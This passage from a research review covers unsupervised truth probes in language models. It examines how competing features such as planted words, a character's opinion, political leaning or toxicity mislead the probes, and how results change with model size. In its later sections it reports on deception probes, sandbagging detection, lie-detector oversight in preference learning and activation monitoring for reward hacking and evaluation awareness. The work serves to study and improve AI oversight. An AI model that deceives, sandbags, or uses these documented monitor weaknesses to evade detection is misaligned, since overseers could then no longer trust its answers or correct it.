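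## Do features that compete with truth grow more prominent too?

Nobody has measured whether the features that compete with truth strengthen as quickly as truth does when models grow. As the two-feature example showed, what a label-free probe finds depends on their relative strength. Experiments have identified features that a probe can find instead of truth, and one comparison suggests that instruction tuning weakens one of these features, but very few of the experiments compare model sizes.

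### A planted word and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran the first controlled tests in 2023. They gave each question an added feature unrelated to the right answer, then checked whether label-free probes predicted the answer or the added feature. They tested T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL and Chinchilla. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with the PCA probe and with k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters.

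The simplest added feature was a word at the end of both texts in each contrast pair, "Banana" for half the pairs and "Shed" for the other half. With film reviews on Chinchilla, all the label-free methods fell to about 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The PCA probe, k-means and a substantial number of CCS runs instead predicted which word had been added, with 100% accuracy.

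This is surprising, because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so the word should cancel out of their difference. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model can also represent combinations of features. Let $\ell$ be +1 for the text that says "positive" and −1 for the one that says "negative", and let $w$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the activation contains a term $c\,\ell\,w\,r$, where $r$ is a direction and $c$ is the term's strength. Among the "positive" texts this term is $c\,w\,r$. It averages to zero because each word appears half the time, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't remove it. Among the "negative" texts it is $-c\,w\,r$. The difference within a pair then contains

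$$c\,w\,r - (-c\,w\,r) = 2c\,w\,r$$

which depends only on the word. The word therefore behaves just like the competing feature in the earlier two-feature example.

In the comments on a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues about these experiments, one of the researchers speculated that models represent such combinations because doing so simplifies computation in later layers. If two yes-or-no features and their combination each have a direction, later layers can compute any function of the two features in a single linear step.

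A more realistic test used prompts that mentioned a character called Alice (not the Alice of the quirky models). They described her as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The last test only implied Alice's opinion. Worked examples showed her naming the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The probe then had to classify a new text.

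| Model | Planted word | Stated opinion | Implied opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | Probes follow the word on two datasets and are near chance on the third | One mention is enough | Unclear, because CCS separates companies from other topics even without the bias |
| T5-FLAN-XXL (instruction-tuned) | More resistant, though some CCS runs follow the word | Takes several mentions (the main test used five) | No effect on accuracy |
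| Chinchilla 70B | Probes follow the word on two datasets, with mixed results on the third | One mention is enough | Almost half of CCS runs follow it, but PCA and k-means stay accurate |

The two T5 models have the same size and architecture, so the difference between their results is good evidence that FLAN tuning makes truth more salient relative to a stated opinion. Other kinds of tuning may not have this effect, because FLAN trains a model to give correct answers to many tasks, whereas training on human ratings can also reward agreeing with the user. In the Llama models discussed earlier, supervised probes for facts transferred worse to sycophantic answers after chat tuning.

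The effect of size is less clear. One mention of Alice's view was enough on both T5-11B and Chinchilla, which is more than six times larger. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, which even a weak model can do, rather than following an opinion. This shortcut doesn't work when the opinion is only implied, and only the largest model's probes followed the implied opinion. That fits the idea that abstract features that compete with truth grow more prominent with size. However, T5-11B's label-free probes couldn't do the topic task in the first place, and T5-FLAN-XXL differs from Chinchilla in tuning as well as size.

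### The same tests on smaller models

Laurito and colleagues repeated the tests on six models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also proposed a remedy called *cluster normalisation*, which averages the two activations in each pair, groups similar averages into clusters, and subtracts the means separately within each cluster. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" pairs, $w$ is the same throughout, so subtracting the mean removes the term $c\,w\,r$. The truth signal remains because it largely cancels out of each pair's average and so has little effect on the clustering.

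The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral 7B.

| Method | Planted word | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| PCA probe | 51% | 68% |
| PCA probe with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Supervised ceiling | 94% | 85% |

CCS scored low in the opinion test, but only a few runs learned Alice's opinion. Most of the others predicted neither her opinion nor the right answer. A competing feature can evidently keep a probe from learning the right answer even when the probe doesn't learn that feature.

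The implied opinion had no such effect on Mistral. Most CCS runs were highly accurate, none followed Alice's opinion, and the PCA probe classified every company text correctly. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the difference from Chinchilla.

The smaller models learned Alice's bias well enough to act on it. With the biased examples, zero-shot accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% on Mistral and from 97% to 17% on Llama 3 8B. I would expect a model too small to represent the bias to ignore it in its answers, so its absence from the probes reflects low salience at the probed layer more than inability to represent it. The Mistral probes used layer 24 of 32, while the Chinchilla probes used layer 30 of 80, which is much earlier in relative terms.

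The prompt can also change how prominent truth is relative to competing features within a single model. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral to judge a set of true and false claims. Adding an instruction to interpret each claim literally and avoid common myths raised the PCA probe's accuracy from 66% to 79%. The supervised ceiling was 81% with or without the instruction, so the instruction made truth much easier to find without labels but no easier to find with them.

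### Agreement, punctuation and tense

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of features that compete with truth, using newer models. They used Llama 3.1 8B for most experiments and the 70B version for questions with no factual answer. Their methods included CCS, the PCA probe, random probes and several ways of prompting the model for an answer. For comparison, they trained supervised probes on correct labels and gave the model correctly labelled examples in its prompt.

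In one set of experiments, the researchers gave the model a grade-school maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked whether the first was more correct than the second. They added a feature to one solution, chosen at random. In the agreement condition, this was a statement in the prompt that a professor had reached the same answer. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation or used the past or future tense.

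| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a professor | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Stays within 5 points |
| Different tense | Stays within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, so unsupervised methods are more likely to find it instead of truth. This is plausible, but they infer salience from how much damage each feature does. Measuring the variance along each feature's direction would test the hypothesis independently.

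Another reason to expect agreement to do more damage is that a professor's answer is evidence about the right answer, while an exclamation mark is not. A probe can follow the professor only if the model represents whether "True" or "False" matches the professor's view. That match is much more useful for a model to compute than a combination of "True" with the number of exclamation marks.

Accuracy also fell for prompting methods, which don't search for a direction. Part of the drop may therefore come from a change in the model's own judgement. Professors are usually right about grade-school maths, so it is reasonable for the model to rely on this one's answer, even though the experiment made that answer uninformative. A probe that recovered the model's judgement perfectly would then reproduce the professor's mistakes.

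### Political leaning and toxicity

Competing features that occur naturally in text can be even stronger. Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a dataset of political statements from a fact-checking website, in which factual correctness was uncorrelated with political leaning. All the methods mostly predicted leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But nearly all the methods still predicted leaning better than correctness when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct.

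This may be partly due to missing knowledge. A statement's politics are often clear from its wording, but checking whether it is true may require a particular budget figure or voting record that an 8-billion-parameter model hasn't learned. Truth would then be harder to read from the model's activations, as well as less prominent.

An experiment on news-site comments gave a similar result without requiring such facts. The "true" label was whether a comment was sexually explicit, and the competing label was whether it was toxic. Almost every label-free method's predictions matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Both experiments used only an 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how the balance between the true and competing labels changes with model size.

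### The one comparison of two sizes

Canavan and colleagues tested both the 8B and 70B models on only one task, detecting malicious computer commands. Only the probe trained on labelled number comparisons did well on the 70B model when nearly all the training examples were safe.

This doesn't show that rivals kept pace with truth. In the two-feature example, if a fraction $q$ of the pairs have the same correct answer, truth's variance after centring is

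$$4q(1-q)\,a^2$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is the full $a^2$, but at $q = 0.99$ it is only $0.04\,a^2$. A rival with a twentieth of truth's original variance would then win. The unbalanced data could make a label-free probe fail on both models even if truth had become far more prominent in the larger one. (The maths results were less tidy than this formula, since training only on incorrect solutions did no harm.)

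Label-free methods already did poorly when half the commands were safe and half were malicious. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) partly blame salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths overall, so length could not help a probe tell them apart, but it could still vary enough within each group for a probe to track length instead.

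Another feature could have made the task too easy. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would rank a safe and a malicious sequence correctly whenever the safe one contained such a command and guess otherwise, giving an AUROC of $0.58 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.79$. No label-free method scored that high on the unbalanced data. The larger model's advantage could partly come from detecting such differences better.

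### Questions with no factual answer

A label-free probe should be unsure about questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on the 70B model by mixing maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. Let $G$ be a method's scores on the maths solutions and $P$ its scores on the political claims, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. They measured *relative confidence* as

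$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

Good scores would vary widely on maths and fall close to the middle of that range on politics. The invented examples below show how the measure works.

| Behaviour of the scores | Var(G) | Var(P) | Difference in means | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about maths only | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 91% |
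| Equally confident about both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Separates maths from politics | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |

Every label-free method scored below 60%, as did the probe trained on number comparisons, though some of the methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two means were equal, 60% would mean the political scores spread 82% as widely as the maths scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated maths from politics, so the strongest feature in the mixture was the type of question. A prompting method that repeatedly fed the model's own labels back to it as examples labelled every politically liberal answer as correct. It also did well on the maths questions, so its accuracy on checkable questions did not predict how it would label the political ones.

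### Do larger models represent more rivals?

There is a good argument that abstract features that compete with truth should strengthen with scale. Predicting text often requires knowing what its author believes, and a better predictor should track the beliefs of more people in more detail. Like Bob's answers in the quirky models, these beliefs flip when a statement is negated, so CCS can't easily distinguish them from truth.

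Farquhar and colleagues expect very capable models to simulate many other agents, including highly capable ones, and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. One commenter on their post went further and argued that a base model has only simulated human views, with no view of its own for a probe to find. If so, the closest thing to truth in the model would be something like an average of what people believe.

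The evidence that competing features grow more prominent comes mostly from supervised probes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that linear probes on Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B could decode both what a character in a story believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work in which representations of others' beliefs became more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. This shows that one class of competing features becomes easier to decode, but doesn't establish that these features take up a larger share of the variance.

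Farquhar and colleagues searched directly for such rivals without success. They built a dataset of claims linked to political groups with mistaken beliefs and tried to show that CCS would discover the groups' beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They thought it moderately likely that Chinchilla was too weak to detect the pattern, but a bug or a failure to generalise could also explain the result. Current models are far more capable than Chinchilla, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

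### Do larger models separate truth more cleanly?

Larger models may also represent truth and competing features in more distinct directions. A PCA probe could still choose the wrong direction, but a little extra information might then be enough to correct it. The survey reports that the all-knowing observer's perspective was fairly stable when prompts changed, while representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive to the wording. This suggests the two differ in ways a method could exploit.

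The best evidence for separation comes from supervised lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three instruction-tuned models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers told the models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed true and false answers after the same character description, so that a probe couldn't tell the answers apart by detecting the description.

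A separate test made truth conflict with following instructions. For example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right format. The table gives AUROCs for supervised probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Answers after the same character description | Truth against instructions |
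|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and their negations, in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and deceptive answers, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, negations and questions where instructions demand the wrong answer | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.105 means that the fact-trained probe usually gave the higher score to the wrong answer in the right format. It had learned something closer to "this is what the model should say here" than to truth. The last probe was trained on equally simple facts, but in a third of its training data the instructions called for the false answer. This was enough to separate the two features, so the model must have represented them in different directions.

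The same training worked on the two Gemma models, where the new probe's AUROC was at least 0.900 on every character test. The older probes also failed on Gemma, often more badly than on Llama, although the Gemma models are less than half the size. These results don't suggest that competing features are a bigger problem in larger models, but the two model families differ too much to establish a trend.

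The success also depends on knowing which competing features to train against. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests designed to expose a known competing feature, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character description. Some other feature, which von Klinski and colleagues did not identify, interfered with the probe.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

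If truth is one of several prominent directions, a method could collect many candidate directions and choose among them. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles, which add up the weighted scores of many probes, from 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. They chose the weights in two ways.

*Consensus weighting* uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that disagree with the current ensemble on at least half of the examples. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but it doesn't favour truth. In the two-feature example, the ensemble tends to settle on whichever feature dominates its first few members, usually the more salient one.

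*Easy-label weighting* scores each probe on easy questions (labelled number comparisons) and gives the better probes exponentially more weight. With the settings used, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these questions counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. Another method trains a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss for the hard questions and a supervised loss for the easy ones.

These methods helped on some tasks and failed on others. On the political statements, only ensembles of principal components matched factual correctness better than they matched political leaning, but on the news comments they followed toxicity, as most of the other methods did. An ensemble with easy-label weights ranked the maths solutions poorly on the mixture of maths and politics. Cluster normalisation, which had worked well against planted words, made no appreciable difference when a professor agreed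 with one of the solutions. Perhaps the maths problems varied so much that the pairs didn't cluster by the professor's view.

Getting enough easy labels is probably less of an obstacle than having truth among the candidate directions and having its direction stay the same on easy and hard questions. Suppose there are ten candidates, and the one for truth is right on 90% of easy questions while the other nine are at chance. With 10 labels, there is about an 18% chance that one of the nine gets at least 9 right, counting either sign. With 20 labels, the chance that one gets at least 18 right is about 0.4%.

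Larger models may meet the second requirement more often, since supervised probes tend to transfer better on them. The improvement on computer commands came from this kind of easy-to-hard transfer. But the tests of ensembles against professors, politics and toxicity all used the 8B model, so the remedies have not been properly tested at the size where they seem most likely to work.

### Measuring the ratio across sizes

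The missing experiment would measure truth and a rival in the same contrast pairs, across several sizes of one model family. Researchers would need labels for both features, but only to evaluate the result. Let $t_i$ be +1 or −1 for the correct answer to question $i$, and let $s_i$ be +1 or −1 for the rival, such as which answer the professor supports. If the two are balanced and independent, the strength and direction of each feature can be estimated from the pair differences $d_i$:

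$$\hat\alpha = \frac1n\sum_i t_i d_i, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac1n\sum_i s_i d_i$$

The ratio of interest is $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2/\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. Above 1, truth has more variance than the rival, and below 1, the rival has more.

Computing the squared lengths directly from the estimated vectors would bias their ratio, because noise adds roughly the same amount to both. If the true values are 1 and 4 and noise adds 1 to each, the ratio appears to be 0.4 instead of 0.25. The bias could differ between models, since wider activations may contain more noise in total. To avoid it, researchers could split the questions in half, estimate each vector separately on each half, and use the dot product of its two estimates as the squared length.

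A natural test would use the seven Qwen 2.5 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. It would have to use identical prompts across sizes, and it should measure the ratio at every layer, because a competing feature that dominates in early layers may fade in later ones. It could also record the angle between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and check whether 20 easy labels are enough to identify truth among the leading components. If this selection improved with size while the ratio stayed flat, larger models would be no easier to probe without labels but much easier to probe with a few.

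## What do these trends predict for frontier models?

Supervised probes will probably keep getting better at separating true from false statements as models improve, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Predictions for label-free probes are much less certain, because the largest models in published tests have 70 billion parameters and nearly all the test questions have answers that people already know. These probes are meant for questions whose answers people don't know.

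### Burns's argument

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, explained in 2022 why he expected label-free methods to work on models that know more than people do. He imagined a model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it got very good at predicting future articles, it would in some sense know things that nobody else did. His argument has five steps:

1. A strong enough model will find it useful to keep track of truth. If a prompt lists very hard questions with correct answers, the model should predict that the next answer will be correct too. To do that, it has to recognise that the earlier answers are true, even if no person could.
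2. Neural networks often represent useful features as directions, so a linear probe has a good chance of reading this one.
3. Truth flips under negation, and few other features do.
4. A search for features with this property should therefore turn up only a few candidates, such as "this is true" and "a human would say this is true".
5. The candidates can be told apart without labels. On a question that only the model can answer, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident.

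Burns usually imagined two to eight candidates at the last step, and thought that even 1,024 would be manageable.

He also guessed that the models of 2022 represented little more than what a human would say is true, and that a separate feature for the model's own view would come later, in models that know more than people. If he is right, the trends so far may mostly describe the growth of the feature for human opinion. Suppose people judge 98% of the statements in a test set correctly. A probe that follows human opinion perfectly scores 98% and gets every remaining statement wrong, so an improvement from 90% to 98% would not be evidence that the probe can read the model's own beliefs.

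The last step looks weakest to me, because people can be confident and wrong. One commenter on Burns's argument made this point about people who are being deceived but think they have all the relevant information. An auditor fooled by a fraud would confidently say the accounts are in order, so the feature for human opinion would be far from 50/50.

Burns worried that a model might have knowledge that it never connects to language. MuZero, a game-playing system, has superhuman concepts of this kind. No probe on text would find such knowledge, even one trained with labels.

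### How many truth-like directions are there?

Fabien Roger tested the idea that there are only a few candidates. He trained CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had dropped only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are about a million candidates.

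Burns replied that the 20 probes might all be detecting the same thing. When two clusters lie far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes separate them. Another of Roger's results supports this reply. When he removed the single direction from the average false activation to the average true one, CCS and supervised probes both fell to about 50% accuracy.

A calculation shows how both results could be true. Suppose the noise is the same in every direction, and the average true and false activations each lie 6 standard deviations from the midpoint between them. Twenty perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{20} = 0.22$ with the line between the averages. Along each direction, the averages lie 1.34 standard deviations from the midpoint, so each probe would be 91% accurate. Removing the activations' component along the line between the averages would reduce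 all 20 probes to chance.

In this example, the probes would make independent errors and any two would disagree on about 16% of questions, so a majority vote would almost always be correct. If the probes instead tracked different features, such as truth and human opinion, they would disagree on particular kinds of question, and voting would help less. Comparing the 20 probes' errors would show which explanation fits better.

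Another commenter described a more extreme case, in which a model has a separate direction for each of $d$ facts, with a value of +1 when a text states the fact and −1 when it denies it. Any choice of signs for these directions gives a probe that flips under negation, so there are $2^d$ truth-like probes, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 facts. Real models probably don't store facts this way, but they might represent groups of facts, such as those that members of one political party accept, and these representations could combine in the same way.

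Roger's probes were also often logically inconsistent. On new questions, their CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input. They often rated both answers to a question as true, or both as false, and still got the question right because they gave the correct answer a higher score. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the third step of Burns's argument.

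### Why Farquhar and colleagues are sceptical

In a post about their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave a probability of over 95% that CCS is unlikely to help directly in implementing alignment strategies. They gave a 70% probability that the same is true of label-free methods based on consistency in general. Both figures come from a poll of five of the researchers.

Their main conceptual objection is that a very capable model will simulate other agents, one of which might be almost identical to the model but wrong about the question at hand. The model might simulate such an agent because working out what would follow if you were wrong is a useful way to reason. The agent would be confident about questions that no human can answer, so Burns's test for human opinion wouldn't rule it out.

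They also doubt that a model's beliefs would be consistent. Keeping a large set of probabilities coherent takes an enormous amount of computation, and a system could be dangerously capable without doing so.

Burns gave an early reply to worries of this kind in an email quoted in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*. He wrote that the method seemed to work in practice and didn't seem to find "weirder features". The later experiments with planted words and opinions did make CCS find such features, but they used deliberately unusual prompts, so Burns's reply may still hold for many ordinary prompts.

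Farquhar and colleagues find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates. They would change their minds about consistency-based methods if someone showed this difference inside a model, designed a loss function whose logic picks out the model's own knowledge, or devised an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a search has found.

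These credences are about usefulness for alignment, so CCS could score 99% on encyclopedia facts in a frontier model without giving the five researchers much reason to update. The five worked on the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent teams. But the evidence since then mostly supports their credences. None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable on all three of their challenges.

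### Extending the curve

The simplest way to forecast probe accuracy is to extend a straight line. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and gains 0.05 with each tenfold increase in parameters, roughly the trend that Nordby, Pais and Parrack found for supervised probes. The line would reach the maximum of 1 after two more tenfold increases, so the trend must level off by then, but the linear fit gives no estimate of where.

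Wu and Wei avoid this problem by tracking the error, $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$. For a supervised probe that reads every layer of the Qwen 2.5 models, with a million labels, they found

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies it by $10^{-0.22} = 0.60$, so it never reaches zero. The table starts both forecasts at 0.90.

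| Increase in parameters | AUROC, straight line | AUROC, power law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 times | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 100 times | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 times | 1.05 (impossible) | 0.98 |

The formula predicts an error of 0.033 for a model with a trillion parameters. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the fit has 72 billion. Wu and Wei tested their laws only on the next larger model in a family. Their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. Being off by 0.02 would matter little for a weak probe, which has a high error, but here it would mean an actual error as low as 0.013 or as high as 0.053.

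The choice of model family makes an even bigger difference. Doubling a model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen 3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral 3. Starting from an error of 0.10, ten doublings would reduce it to 0.006 at the Qwen rate and 0.048 at the Ministral rate.

Individual models also deviate from the trend. In Nordby, Pais and Parrack's sweep of 12 models, size explained about two-thirds of the variance. If the models were evenly spaced in size on a logarithmic scale, a typical model would be about 3 points of AUROC off the trend line, which is as much as the trend predicts for a fourfold difference in size.

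Parameter count is a poor measure of current models. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish it, and many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For a model that has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.97 from the larger number and 0.93 from the smaller one. Wu and Wei tested only dense models, so their results can't establish which number to use. The difference between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B suggests that training data matters too. A general capability score would probably be a better basis for forecasts.

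Wu and Wei also found that the probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score on the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, but only 240 on the largest. So on questions that people can check, the advantage of not needing labels shrinks as models grow. The drop might also mean that truth becomes more prominent in larger models, because a probe with few labels depends more on the features that stand out. But even 240 labels specify which feature the probe should find, and CCS doesn't get that help.

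### A trend that changed sign

A trend can also reverse. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared TruthfulQA and HellaSwag scores for 63 base models from 16 families. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and Amin uses it as a measure of reasoning. Across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989, so models that did better on HellaSwag did worse on TruthfulQA. Among large models from several other families, the correlation was above +0.78.

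The usual explanation is that as small models get better at imitating human text, they pick up more of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, and only stronger models learn that these are wrong.

To find the turning point, Amin divided the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in HellaSwag score from each model size to the next. If HellaSwag rises by 10 points while TruthfulQA falls by 2, the ratio is −0.2. The ratio crossed zero at about 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family, 3.5 billion in Pythia and 7 billion in Falcon. It was never negative in the Phi and Qwen 3 families, which Amin attributes to more carefully selected training data. Someone who had studied only small Pythia models might have predicted that truthfulness would keep falling as models grew.

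Some of the evidence is weaker than Amin suggests. The 95% interval for Pythia's turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends beyond the largest Pythia model. Amin used OLMo's scores to calibrate the predicted boundary, so OLMo's ratio of exactly zero between 1 and 7 billion parameters isn't fully independent confirmation. The relationship weakened again in models with 30 to 72 billion parameters. The correlation of +0.72 that Amin reports across 34 frontier models is between coding and science scores, so it isn't evidence about truthfulness.

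These scores also measure the models' answers, and a truth direction could get clearer while the answers get worse. Amin did examine activations in 40 of the models and found no conflict between reasoning and truthfulness in 38. However, the test counted a conflict only if activations for the two kinds of prompt pointed in strongly opposing directions, with a cosine below −0.5. Activations for ordinary prompts usually have a lot in common, so a cosine that low would be rare for almost any two topics.

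Something similar could still happen to label-free probes. If a model learns popular misconceptions before it learns that they are wrong, human opinion could at first become more prominent relative to truth. A label-free probe would then get worse with size before it got better. The test on three sizes of LLaMA 2 could easily miss this, especially since it used undisputed facts.

### Better on one dataset, no better on the next

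Even a smooth upward trend may hold only for the probe's training data. The table covers the supervised deception probes mentioned earlier, which researchers tested on three sizes of Llama. They trained the probes on roleplaying, in which characters reply honestly or deceptively, and then tested them on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

| Model | AUROC on new roleplaying examples | AUROC on sandbagging |
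|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.863 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.908 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.936 | 0.157 |

A power law fitted to the roleplaying scores predicts a score of about 0.97 for a 70-billion-parameter model, but such a score would not by itself show that the probe is a dependable lie detector. On sandbagging, all three probes usually gave honest answers the higher deception score, and the largest model's probe did so most often. The standard errors are between 0.012 and 0.016, so the low score at 8 billion parameters is unlikely to be due to chance.

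The formats may explain the reversal, because the roleplaying examples are free dialogue and the sandbagging examples are multiple choice. Also, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses, and the smaller models only read them.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for supervised probes on Llama 3.3 70B itself, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Deception probes may begin to transfer in larger models. However, one of the paper's two training sets used contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, so the training data may explain the better results. Training and testing on every combination of the same three datasets at 70 billion parameters would help separate the two explanations.

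Probes for factual truth have transferred better than this. In *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?*, the best probe set-up recovered 92% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the target dataset, though only 36% of set-ups recovered more than 80%. The test used the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model and covered no other model sizes.

Some of the lost transfer seems recoverable. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* had a language model read the examples that activated each principal component most and least, then judge whether the component represented a general kind of deception. Limiting a supervised probe to the most promising components closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. A similar judge could help choose among the candidates that a label-free search finds, though it would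 be less useful on questions it can't answer itself.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) used supervised probes as lie detectors while collecting ratings to train Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters. Responses that the probe flagged as deceptive went to a trusted reviewer, and the rest went to a cheaper one that could be fooled. With the probe set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for the largest.

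Probes raised many more false alarms when they were trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deceptive responses, a probe trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama 70B, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. On Qwen 32B, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. Probes on larger models still need training data that resembles the data they will be used on.

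### Probes on current systems

No one appears to have published a test of a label-free truth probe on a frontier model. The largest models in published tests are Chinchilla, LLaMA 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, the newest of which came out in 2024. Internal Coherence Maximization, which also needs no labels, has worked on Claude models, but it isn't a probe.

Developers study the internals of their strongest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that card, an automated system looked for features related to reward hacking, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it). The system flagged transcripts where one of these features was unusually active, then grouped them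 and filtered for worrying behaviour.

These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations down into many simpler features. Like an unsupervised probe, it learns without labels, but someone still has to decide which feature stands for deception, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. A deception feature also differs from a truth feature, because it could stay inactive when a model sincerely makes a false claim and become active when a model accurately describes somebody else's lie.

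Like truth, evaluation awareness becomes easier to read as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a power law for it across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on evaluation awareness, which covers experiments that suppress the model's internal representation of it.

The probes deployed on Google's Gemini models are supervised and detect misuse rather than truth. They learn from labelled examples of requests that people can recognise as harmful. Their success shows that probes can be practical on a frontier model, but it isn't evidence that unsupervised probes can find truth in one.

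Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, but they could run a label-free test on much larger open ones. *Did You Lie?* already used trained probes on models with up to a trillion parameters. A test with a thousand contrast pairs would only require running 2,000 short texts through the model.

A probe's results would be harder to check on questions without known answers. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* found that models often agree because they make the same mistakes, so a probe that matched the majority answer of several strong models might have found either the truth or a shared error.

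### If truth's relative salience rises, stays level or falls

The prospects for label-free probes depend largely on whether truth becomes more prominent relative to its strongest competitor. Suppose truth is the most salient feature in a share $s$ of tasks. A PCA probe reaches the supervised ceiling $c$ on those tasks and scores 50% on the rest, so its average accuracy and recovery gap are

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,c + 0.5\,(1-s), \qquad \text{gap} = (1-s)(c - 0.5)$$

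The table starts with an invented current model and compares three possible successors, all with a higher ceiling.

| Truth's relative salience | Share of tasks where truth leads | Supervised ceiling | PCA probe | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| Rises | 90% | 96% | 91% | 5 points |
| Stays level | 60% | 96% | 78% | 18 points |
| Falls | 30% | 96% | 64% | 32 points |

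If salience rises, label-free accuracy should improve faster than the ceiling. PCA and CCS probes should agree more often, and it should take more repetitions of a character's opinion before they pick up that opinion instead of the truth. Mixing different kinds of text should also reduce their accuracy less than it does now.

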